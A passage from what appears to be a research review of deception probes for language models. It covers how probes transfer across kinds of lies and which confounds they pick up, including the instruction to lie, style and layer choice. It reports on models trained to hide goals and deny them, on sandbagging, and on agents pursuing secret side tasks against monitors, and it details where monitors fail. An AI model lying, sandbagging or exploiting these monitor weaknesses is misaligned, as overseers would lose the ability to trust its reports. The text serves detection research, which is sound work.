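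Yoo and Skapars next searched for the components that do carry over. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever of the 100 components most improved the AUROC on the new scenario, and stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001. At every step they fitted the probe's weights on role-play data alone. The search selected an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. With only these components, the role-play probe's AUROC rose to 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to that of probes trained directly on those scenarios.

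The search uses labeled examples from the new scenario to choose components, so it gives an upper limit on transfer, and a monitor's builder could not use it in advance. Simpler rules did not find the same components. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave no better transfer than using the full probe. Choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the new scenario worked well on Report but fell below chance on Sandbagging. The Sandbagging result is consistent with the formula above, because the ranking used the size of each weight and ignored its sign, so it could pick a component that separates sandbagging strongly but in the opposite direction from role-play.

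The role-play probe may have scored well on Confirm by detecting denials rather than deception. The two components it relied on most both contrast denials with admissions, partly through words such as "No", and the deceptive answer in Confirm is a denial.

### Choosing components by description

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without looking at the new scenarios. For each of the 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to mark down anything that depended on phrasing. No component got more than a 6. Nineteen got a 6 in both of two runs, and Yoo and Skapars trained a role-play probe on those alone.

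This probe scored 0.881 on Report, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary role-play probe and the best result the search had found. It scored 0.662 on Sandbagging, closing only 25% of the gap. Confirm had little room for improvement. The 19 chosen components beat the 81 rejected ones on all three datasets, so the descriptions did contain useful information.

The ratings also missed some components that transferred. The search picked five components for more than one scenario, and three of those got top ratings. One of the three contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which is plausible as a general sign of deception. Another of the five, rated only 3, mostly contrasts language about medical leave with language about a project's status, a description that gives no reason to expect it to help detect insider trading.

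Yoo and Skapars state that they did no causal validation, such as ablating the chosen components. The experiment also used only one model and one training set. It still matters for the assurance claim because the ratings are a check that requires no intervention and no data from the new scenario. Using the ratings improved transfer in both cases where improvement was possible, but by such different amounts that the ratings would be a poor predictor of how well the next probe will work.

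### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked which choices in building an instruction-pair probe affect how well it transfers. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

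They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment, bluffing and forged evidence, and tested the probes on ten datasets. Some datasets came from the 2025 probe study, and others from MASK, a benchmark that gives models incentives to lie, or the Liars' Bench collection discussed below. Gemma generated all the answers.

| Test set | Original instructions | Best of the 16 kinds |
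|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game: told to convince the user of something | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK: producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK: repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK: pressure to lie about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe for all ten datasets, which the researchers chose using a small validation sample, averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the original instructions. Picking a different probe for each dataset gained 0.108, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers picked each probe after seeing the results. To test whether one could choose a probe in advance, they generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe built for that kind ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with about three expected by chance,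 and beat the original probe on 12.

As in the experiment by Yoo and Skapars, the information was present. For nine of the ten test sets, a probe trained on that set reached at least 0.993.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Their variance result doesn't establish this, because the two training classes differ only in the instruction. The instruction would have the largest effect whether the probe detects an intention or just responds to being told to deceive. One of their examples points to the second possibility. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about the software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged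 the answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies scored it as honest.

### Lies that probes rank backward

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to include lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. A model may lie about the world, about itself or about something in its context that the user can't see. Open models produced all the lies themselves. Cooney and colleagues report that instruction-pair probes did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

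*Beyond Liars' Bench* looks for the cause by varying the probe, the layer and the lies used for training. Its main comparison adds 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the usual training data, and tests on four parts of the benchmark with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives AUROCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through the network. The right-hand column gives, as a ceiling, the scores of probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

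| The lie | Probe from other lies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user that the model is, for example, human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The score of 0.13 means that the probe separated the answers well but ranked the honest ones as more deceptive. One backdoor probe's score of 0.106 also indicates a reversed ranking. In the original benchmark, a probe showed the same reversal on these denials in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a score of 0.12. The reversal was weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where the score was 0.35.

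*Beyond Liars' Bench* attributes the reversal to safety training. When a model falsely says it doesn't know how to make something dangerous, the lie resembles a refusal, while the honest answer admits hazardous knowledge. If a probe has partly learned to separate proper from improper assistant behavior, it would score the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie, though nobody has confirmed this explanation by intervening on the model.

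Changing the type of probe didn't help. Quadratic probes, probes restricted to a two-dimensional "truth" subspace and probes on SAE features all had roughly the same difficulties as logistic regression. Training on a mix of the three kinds of lies didn't give the best result on any of the four tests.

### A game with hidden roles

The most striking success with a simple probe comes from *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), in which language models play a text version of the party game of that name. Two "impostors" secretly kill the other players, the "crewmates", and try to avoid being voted out at meetings. The prompt explains the rules but doesn't suggest any particular deception, so an impostor has to invent its own alibis and accusations.

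A probe trained on instruction pairs with Microsoft's Phi-4 was tested on the game. Measured against labels from GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception more broadly, which includes true but misleading statements.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the deception label nearly matches whether the player is an impostor. The impostor's prompt includes its role and an instruction to craft its speech carefully. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 when its input included that prompt, but 0.653 when its input was only the player's action. About three-quarters of those actions were not speech, and a move from one room to another may show little sign of deception.

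The probe scored 0.984 on speech alone. In that test, the model seems to have processed the player's statement without the preceding prompt or reasoning. If so, the probe can't have picked up the player's role from the prompt. But the model would also have had no information about whether "I saw orange near the body" was false, so the probe may have responded to how impostors talk. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also noticed that the probe fired on harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

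A separate experiment on Llama 3.3 70B tested whether SAE features could tell impostors from crewmates. A feature labeled as relating to the assistant promoting honesty scored 0.967, and one labeled as relating to acts of deception scored 0.851. The top features were then used to steer the model toward making impostors more honest. Small amounts of steering changed nothing, and large amounts produced confused text. One steered impostor repeatedly said it was honest, in broken sentences, but did nothing in particular.

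These features detect deception, but nobody has shown that they control it. That isn't yet a counterexample to the idea that a good detector must read something the model uses. The researchers tried the steering settings by hand and judged the results from examples, and they didn't ablate the features to see whether impostors would stop lying. The feature labels were also unreliable. A feature described as "contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.182, well below chance.

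### Model size

Lies seem to be easier to detect in larger and more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, including the instruction-pair probe, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. The models gave false answers to trivia questions because a prompt had told or pressured them to. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This may partly explain why instruction-pair probes did so well on sandbagging in 2025 but scored only 0.518 with Gemma 2 9B.

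Model size can't fully explain why some probes transfer and others fail. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer from lies about geography to lies about science and history in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, while the 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge came from Llama 3.3 70B. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared that larger model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and found much the same pattern of successes and failures in both.

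A deception probe can seem not to transfer because the best layer for the training scenario is a bad one for the test scenario. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) separates this problem from real differences between kinds of deception.

### Similarity and open instructions

The perfect scores in *Rift* came from an easy test, which involved new topics but not a new scenario. The lies about geography, science and history all used one prompt template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned the template.

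Probes trained on one-sentence facts could detect concealed insider trading, so transfer seems to depend little on similar subject matter. It may depend more on the form of the lie. Yoo and Skapars got their best transfer where the deceptive answer was a denial, and their probe had mostly learned to recognize denials.

Probes also tend to do better when the prompt openly calls for deception. The original probe in Natarajan and colleagues' tests and the probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* all scored highest on the Convincing Game, which instructs the model to persuade the user. Scores were much lower when the model lied because of pressure or a harmful context. Ying and colleagues found a similar gap in probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. These probes transferred to most of the 2025 deception scenarios but scored only about 0.55 to 0.62 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons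 its earlier answer because a user with impressive credentials prefers another.

Sandbagging doesn't fit this pattern. The prompt explicitly instructs the model to sandbag, yet this was the hardest test for Yoo and Skapars and one of the hardest for Natarajan and colleagues. A model that sandbags may give a wrong answer without the denials and cover stories that appear in other lies.

Cooney and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of an instruction. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. Some assumed that the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Others fabricated citations or did badly on math questions in English. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from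 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these lies, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them.

They then put the gender secret in a prompt, without the special training, and the probe still did little better than chance. Its difficulty therefore seems to come from the kind of lie rather than the training. A second probe, which Cooney and colleagues had trained on answers to the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 when the secret was in the prompt. Its median across all the trained models was 0.65, so the training probably did affect that probe's performance.

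### Broader training data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many of these failures come from narrow training data. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including chats, deception games and agents misreporting what their tools returned. Almost all the lies contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so labeling them doesn't require examining the model.

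Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on lies that the transcript can't reveal, because a model that denies having a hidden goal uses the same words whether or not the denial is true. Seven of the test models were of the kind that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide a behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an eighth to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny doing so. The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 on the one that underperformed at math. Chinese models also made false statements about politically sensitive topics without being prompted to lie, and the probes scored at least 0.98 on these in all but the smallest model tested.

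Because this result doesn't depend on intervening on the activations, it is strong evidence that correlational probes can detect deception with a new cause. The data may not be the only reason for the result, since Hollinsworth and colleagues also used larger probes that read several layers at once. They often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" too, and compared the probe's scores for the two possible replies. On the eight models with hidden goals, the model's own leaning toward yes or no (median AUROC 0.913) did about as well as the probe (0.908). Asking the model had been useless with sleeper agents, though.

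The effect of the training data is clearest in tests on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. The probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of a plateau. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The reported catch rates at 1% false positives are less informative, because the researchers set each threshold using harmless steps from the test itself.

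Small increases in variety have not had the same effect. When Cooney and colleagues used a more varied set of instruction pairs, median accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The 1,000 extra examples in *Beyond Liars' Bench* covered three kinds of lies, but all came from one dataset. Varying the format and situation may matter more than varying the type of lie.

### Predicting which probes will transfer

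Ying and colleagues found a quantity that predicts transfer almost perfectly. Take a probe direction w_A from one kind of lie, a direction w_B from another, and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the second kind. The quantity is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in how well the first probe did on the second kind of lie, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the two directions.

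The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. If w_B separates lies from honest answers nearly perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate closely with w_B's must also do well, so the 98% is not very surprising. The correlation helps explain transfer after the fact, because it shows that two probes can point in quite different directions and still give similar scores wherever the activations vary. But computing it requires w_B, which comes from labeled examples of the new kind of lie, and anyone who had those examples could test the old probe on them directly.

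## Control tests of what deception probes respond to

The deceptive answers in a dataset usually share something besides deception. For example, they may all follow a prompt that told the model to lie, or involve more role-play than the honest answers. A probe can score well by detecting such a feature, called a confound, as long as the feature and deception occur together. Researchers can test for confounds without altering the model's activations by building examples in which only one of the two is present.

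A simple model shows what to expect. Let D be 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one, let C be 1 when the confound is present, and suppose that a probe's score is

score = a·D + b·C + noise

If D and the confound C are equal in every training example, the score reduces to (a + b)·D plus noise, and the labels can't determine how much of the total comes from a and how much from b. New examples can separate the two. When C is the same throughout, the scores of deceptive and honest answers differ only by a. When every answer is honest, a nonzero b can cause false alarms. When C is always the opposite of D, the difference is a − b, so a probe that relies mostly on the confound ranks the answers backward.

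### Being told to lie and lying

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, by Sachin Kumar, reports several control tests on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For the main dataset, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when prompted to answer honestly and once when prompted to give a deliberately false answer. Kumar trained linear probes on the last token of each answer. The best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

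But the models often failed to lie. Told to lie about which mammal builds a lodge, one model described the beaver. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer. These failures are a useful control because the prompt is the same whether or not the model lies. The probe did about equally well in both cases. With the 27B model, its AUROC was 1.000 where the model had lied and 0.998 where it had not. With the 4B model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999.

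Kumar's check for lying was crude because it only looked for the exact wording of the reference answer. One reply correctly placed the musical *South Pacific* in World War II, but the check counted it as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Still, such errors are unlikely to explain near-perfect scores on answers that mostly weren't lies.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive prompts, and a model that lies at rate d_h after honest prompts and d_d after deceptive ones,

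agreement = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

Gemma 27B lied on 61.6% of questions when told to. A perfect lie detector could give every lie one score and every other answer a lower one. If researchers graded that detector on whether the prompt told the model to lie, and Gemma never lied after an honest prompt, the detector's AUROC would be only 0.81. Kumar's probe scored 1.000, so it must have responded to something besides the lie itself.

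Researchers can calculate this agreement from the model's behavior alone, before training a probe. In Jayabahu's experiments, models played a game in which the prompt told them to mislead a rival about a secret value. The agreement ranged from 0.52, when the prompt suggested considering whether it was wise to reveal the value, to 1.00, when it ordered some models to lie. When the agreement is 1.00, no example from the same setup can show which label a probe has learned.

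Jayabahu also tested probes on responses that contained no lies. The model received an honest or a deceptive instruction, followed by a prewritten response that didn't mention the secret value. Probes still identified which type of instruction the model had received, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. When both the game episodes and the wording of the instructions were new, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.95. These probes resemble the instruction-pair probes that Natarajan and colleagues studied. Both learn to predict which prompt came before a fixed response, and a high score on that task is not evidence that a probe detects lies.

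A more favorable interpretation is that a model told to lie has some intention to deceive even when it fails, and a monitor should detect that intention. Kumar doesn't rule this out but, given the nearly identical scores, favors the simpler explanation that the probe detects the prompt condition. The probes also reached AUROCs above 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of the layers. Kumar suspected that early layers were encoding the system prompt and excluded the first 30% when choosing where to probe.

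The difference matters for monitoring, because anyone who can read a prompt that orders deception doesn't need a probe to detect the order.

### Transfer between three datasets

Kumar built two more datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. In one, the model played characters who deceive. In the other, which drew on the MASK benchmark, the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. A fourth dataset, on sandbagging, failed because almost no examples passed the filters.

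If one direction represented deception in general, a probe trained on any of the three datasets should work on the others. Kumar set the threshold in advance at an AUROC of 0.90, and no probe reached it on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

| Training data | Test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered falsehoods | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Ordered falsehoods | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
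| Role-play | Ordered falsehoods | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Ordered falsehoods | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

The score of 0.147 is a reversed signal, like the one on denials of hazardous knowledge. The simple model predicts a reversal when a probe relies on a confound whose correlation with the label is reversed in the new data, though Kumar didn't identify the confound in this case.

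Jayabahu deliberately produced a similar reversal. In this version of the game, a model learned through rewards to tell an ally the secret value and to tell a rival the opposite. The true value and the rewarded answer are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations can't distinguish them. A probe trained on ally conversations to read the true value scored 0.006 on rival conversations at the final layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000.

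The near-zero score therefore didn't mean that the activations had lost the true value. But the prompt stated the value, so the second probe may have just read a stored copy. That probe also had about twice as much training data, including labeled conversations with rivals, which a monitor's builder may not have.

To check whether a poor choice of layer had caused the transfer failures, Kumar retrained the 12B and 27B probes at the layer that worked best on the test data. Average transfer didn't improve, and at 27B it fell from 0.602 to 0.574. This would suggest that the model represents deception differently across the datasets. However, the reported starting averages of 0.711 and 0.602 don't match the transfer results in the table above, which average 0.575 and 0.418 for these models, so this conclusion is tentative.

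Kumar also concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. The averages support this only weakly, since they rise slightly from 0.53 at 1B to 0.58 at 12B and then drop to 0.42 at 27B.

In a separate test, the direction along which activations varied most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 on the main dataset, while a probe using the top five directions scored at least 0.90. A linear probe, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on that dataset, so the test is weak evidence for Kumar's conclusion that deception isn't represented by a single direction. The poor transfer is better evidence that no one direction represents all kinds of deception.

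### Writing styles and the choice of layer

Kumar tested whether writing style affected the probes by adding the same style instruction, such as an order to talk like a pirate, to the honest and deceptive prompts. Because both sets of prompts had the same style, the style alone couldn't reveal which answers were deceptive. A drop in AUROC would therefore mean the style had weakened or obscured whatever signal the probe was using.

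Kumar tested eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The average AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. At 27B, the probe was nearly perfect on ordinary answers but scored no higher than 0.544 on any style, so a user could have made it fail unintentionally by asking for answers in a pirate style.

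Kumar then retrained the 4B and 27B probes on the original data plus answers in the pirate, academic, robotic and poetic styles. The new probes averaged 0.979 (4B) and 0.983 (27B) on the other four styles. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, and that larger models aren't inherently harder to monitor.

The 27B probe had also moved from layer 27 to layer 34, however. Kumar tested a probe without the extra styles at layer 34 too, which allows a comparison on the four styles that were absent from training:

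| Style | Original data, layer 27 | Original data, layer 34 | Four other styles added, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer. The extra styles also helped, especially with sarcasm, but account for only 0.062 of the total gain of 0.498. The collapse at 27B may therefore be due more to the choice of layer than to model size or training data. The 4B probe without extra styles also improved between the two experiments, from an average of 0.78 to 0.92 on these four styles, and Kumar reports no change of layer that would explain this.

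Ordinary test data did not reveal this. Every layer past the first 30% of the network had an AUROC above 0.996 on unstyled answers, so those scores gave almost no reason to choose layer 34 over layer 27.

The extra styles also don't solve the prompt problem, because every deceptive answer, styled or not, still followed an instruction to lie. As Kumar acknowledges, the improved probe may just detect that instruction more reliably.

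### Testing for uncertainty

Another possible confound is uncertainty. Earlier work had found that models are less certain about the next token when they lie, so a deception probe might only be detecting that uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of token i. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token is almost certain.

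Kumar estimated the entropy at each probe's layer using the "logit lens", which converts a layer's activations into token probabilities as if it were the final layer. If the probes were detecting entropy, their scores should have a correlation with it above 0.8, and removing the entropy-related part of the saved activations should lower the AUROC by more than 0.10. Kumar fixed both thresholds in advance.

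Neither prediction held for any of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The strongest correlation was 0.454 in absolute value, and the largest drop in AUROC was 0.004. Deceptive answers didn't consistently have higher entropy than honest ones. In the main dataset, their entropy was clearly higher at 4B and lower at 27B. These results are good evidence against the entropy explanation, and they required no intervention on the running model. But the same probes failed the prompt and style tests, so ruling out entropy revealed little about the other confounds.

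### Falsehoods that aren't meant to deceive

Gupta and colleagues tested probes only on honest answers. They used two of the 2025 strategic deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play. In their tests, the model said false or deceptive-sounding things without trying to mislead the user, such as when playing "wrong answers only" or rehearsing a scene in which a student makes up an excuse for late homework.

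The role-play probe and the instruction-pair probe both flagged between 87% and 100% of the answers in the tests of sarcasm, giving only wrong answers, counterfactuals and reciting a line. They both flagged fewer than 36% of the answers when the model translated a deceptive line, paraphrased one, or played an alien new to Earth. When the model played a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%.

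These results are hard to explain with a single confound. Reciting, translating and paraphrasing all involve someone else's deceptive words, but only recitation caused mass false alarms, possibly because a recited line has the same form as a real lie, while the other tasks change the language or introduce the line as a paraphrase. The alien may also have said fewer false things than the peasant. In the researchers' examples, the alien correctly implies that Russia is the largest country, while the peasant claims that the human eye can see evil spirits.

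Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play, false information or topics related to deception, rather than an intention to deceive. They limit this conclusion to the probes and conditions they tested. One of those conditions puts the instruction-pair probe at a disadvantage, because its training data left out the end of each statement but the tests averaged its scores over whole responses.

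Whether these alarms are mistakes also depends on the probe's purpose. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) treat false statements made in character as lies that a probe should catch, provided the model's default assistant persona knows they are false. They reason that false information can harm a user regardless of why the model provides it. By that standard, the role-play probe's alarms about the peasant were often correct.

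Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, using 15 personas that included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. In the basic version of their test, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the persona prompt. In a stricter version, the true and false answers follow the same persona prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially on the stricter version.

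To find out why, the researchers built three datasets in which the true answer always had the opposite value on a suspected confound:

- Likelihood: earlier examples and a scoring rule reward false answers, making a false answer more likely than a true one.
- Persona belief: the prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell it to say so.
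- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the choices are "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true from false persona answers better than the earlier probes. The result suggests control tests can help researchers improve probes, although the researchers designed this one after learning how the others had failed.

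### Comparing probes with the text

A probe is of limited use if the model's words already reveal the deception, so researchers compare it with a classifier that reads only the text. The gain from adding activations is sometimes called the "black-to-white boost", a term associated with *Benchmarking deception probes via black-to-white performance boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim. Kumar describes the probes' advantage over text-only methods in that work as modest.

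Kumar's own boosts look much larger, between 0.44 and 0.52 AUROC, but the text classifier only counted words and scored below chance on the two largest models. Subtracting a score below 0.5 exaggerates the boost. The classifier's poor performance also gives some reason to doubt Kumar's suggestion that the probes relied on stylistic differences, because a word counter should detect at least some of those.

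In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs (2026)*, a similar classifier based on word frequencies detected sycophancy with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97 on two sets of Gemma answers, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. On Llama answers, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. Most of the probes' success could have come from the same verbal cues, though the probes may not have used them.

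Text classifiers need controls too. *Tells of a Lying Machine (2026)* studies language models playing Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their roles. Word-based classifiers could tell the roles apart, but they did at least as well at separating roles that don't involve deception, such as ordinary villagers and their allies with special powers. They seemed to be recognizing how players in different roles talk. The same check would suit an activation probe trained on a hidden-role game.

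Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured more systematically how much activations help in detecting lies. They used the part of Liars' Bench in which four models are prompted to answer truthfully or to deceive, then judge whether statements are true. They used small neural networks to identify the lies. With only the text of the question and reply, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Full access to the models' internals raised it by 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma.

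On average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each further layer added no more than 0.01. A detector with that one layer, trained on 100 examples, averaged 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for detectors trained on 3,000 examples without hidden layers.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the activations revealed the lies. The text classifier's input was limited to compressed word counts and excluded the system prompt, while the activations could contain traces of that prompt, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. Including the prompt in the classifier's input would have made its task much easier.

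With full access and the most training data, the detectors' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original task to 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds of lies. When a model chose a wrong answer in a harmful context, the detectors did best with only the text and a summary of the model's output probabilities, and adding activations made them slightly worse. Once activations were included, more training data also tended to reduce transfer, even as scores on the original task kept rising. These tests also suggest that extra access and data may have helped the detectors learn the instruction to lie rather than anything these lies have in common.

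Denamganaï argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only when the transcript doesn't settle the question. In practice, a text monitor may also miss evidence in the transcript, so a probe can still be useful when the transcript does settle it. The clearest test, though, uses honest and deceptive answers with the same wording.

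Hollinsworth and colleagues ran such a test with two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

Wording can't explain this result, but the two models' different training could also have affected their activations. The tests on eight models with hidden goals avoided that problem by comparing each model's denial of its real goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. This required questions that mentioned different goals, so their wording differed.

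The model that secretly promoted the fictional company Bird Labs had learned to do so only when its prompt identified the user as a business customer. In those conversations, the probe detected its false denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt identified the user as being on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. The probe therefore didn't simply detect that the model had been trained to have a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona might, in a sense, believe that it has no such goal.

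Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared probes with text monitors on agents carrying out secret side tasks, where the text often does contain evidence. On BashArena, a set of computer administration tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.976 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The differences could be much larger at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after an agent began its side task than a text monitor using the model Kimi K3 did.

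### Controls and the assurance claim

Control tests weaken one version of the assurance claim, because they can identify in advance some probes that will stop working in new situations. Without ablating or steering anything, a developer who ran the sarcasm and recitation tests would know before deployment that the 2025 role-play probe would trigger constant false alarms in a creative writing app.

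It is hard to tell in advance which probe will work. Jayabahu compared two probes on a version of Llama 3.1 8B instructed to lie to rivals. Both had perfect accuracy on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. Only examples where the true value differed from the expected answer could show which probe to trust, and to build them, someone had to already suspect that the two were confounded.

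Passing a control is therefore evidence only about the confound that the control tests. Kumar's probes passed the entropy test but still responded to the prompt condition. The probe trained on extra styles worked on new styles, but that result didn't show that it detected lies. The probe from von Klinski and colleagues has passed three well-designed tests, but a new situation could contain a confound that those tests didn't check for. None of these controls covers a model optimized against its monitor.

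The instruction to deceive is the hardest confound to remove for most deception probes, because researchers use it to produce their examples. Kumar argues that separating deception from the prompt condition would require naturalistic examples of deception that no system prompt induced.

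## Predicting deception that nobody instructed

When an AI agent misleads its user in ordinary use, usually nobody has told it to. Developers most want to predict this kind of deception, but most probes are trained on instructed deception, and a high overall score can hide a difference in how well a probe performs on the two kinds.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained linear probes to recognize lies by an assistant that holds sensitive information. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.98. However, only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test answers came from prompts without an added instruction to deceive. A probe that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the others would score almost the same:

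(2,806 × 1 + 122 × 0.5) / 2,928 = 0.979

The researchers therefore tested the two kinds of lies separately, measuring how often a lie scored higher than the truthful answer to the same question. The rate was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies, depending on the model and the probe's training data, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for uninstructed lies. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the probes flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

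The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the probes are broken, because the missed lies are subtle. In one example, a religious leader asks an AI system in charge of shipments whether donations are safe. An audit has found that explosives passed through its checkpoint. The "deceptive" and "truthful" answers both admit this in nearly the same words, and the probe scored both 0.09. The truthful answer even starts by claiming that all shipments arrived without incident. It's hard to say whether the probe or the label is wrong.

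### Deciding what counts as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that such labels are the main bottleneck in research on deception detectors. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Much behavior that looks like strategic deception may have a simpler explanation.

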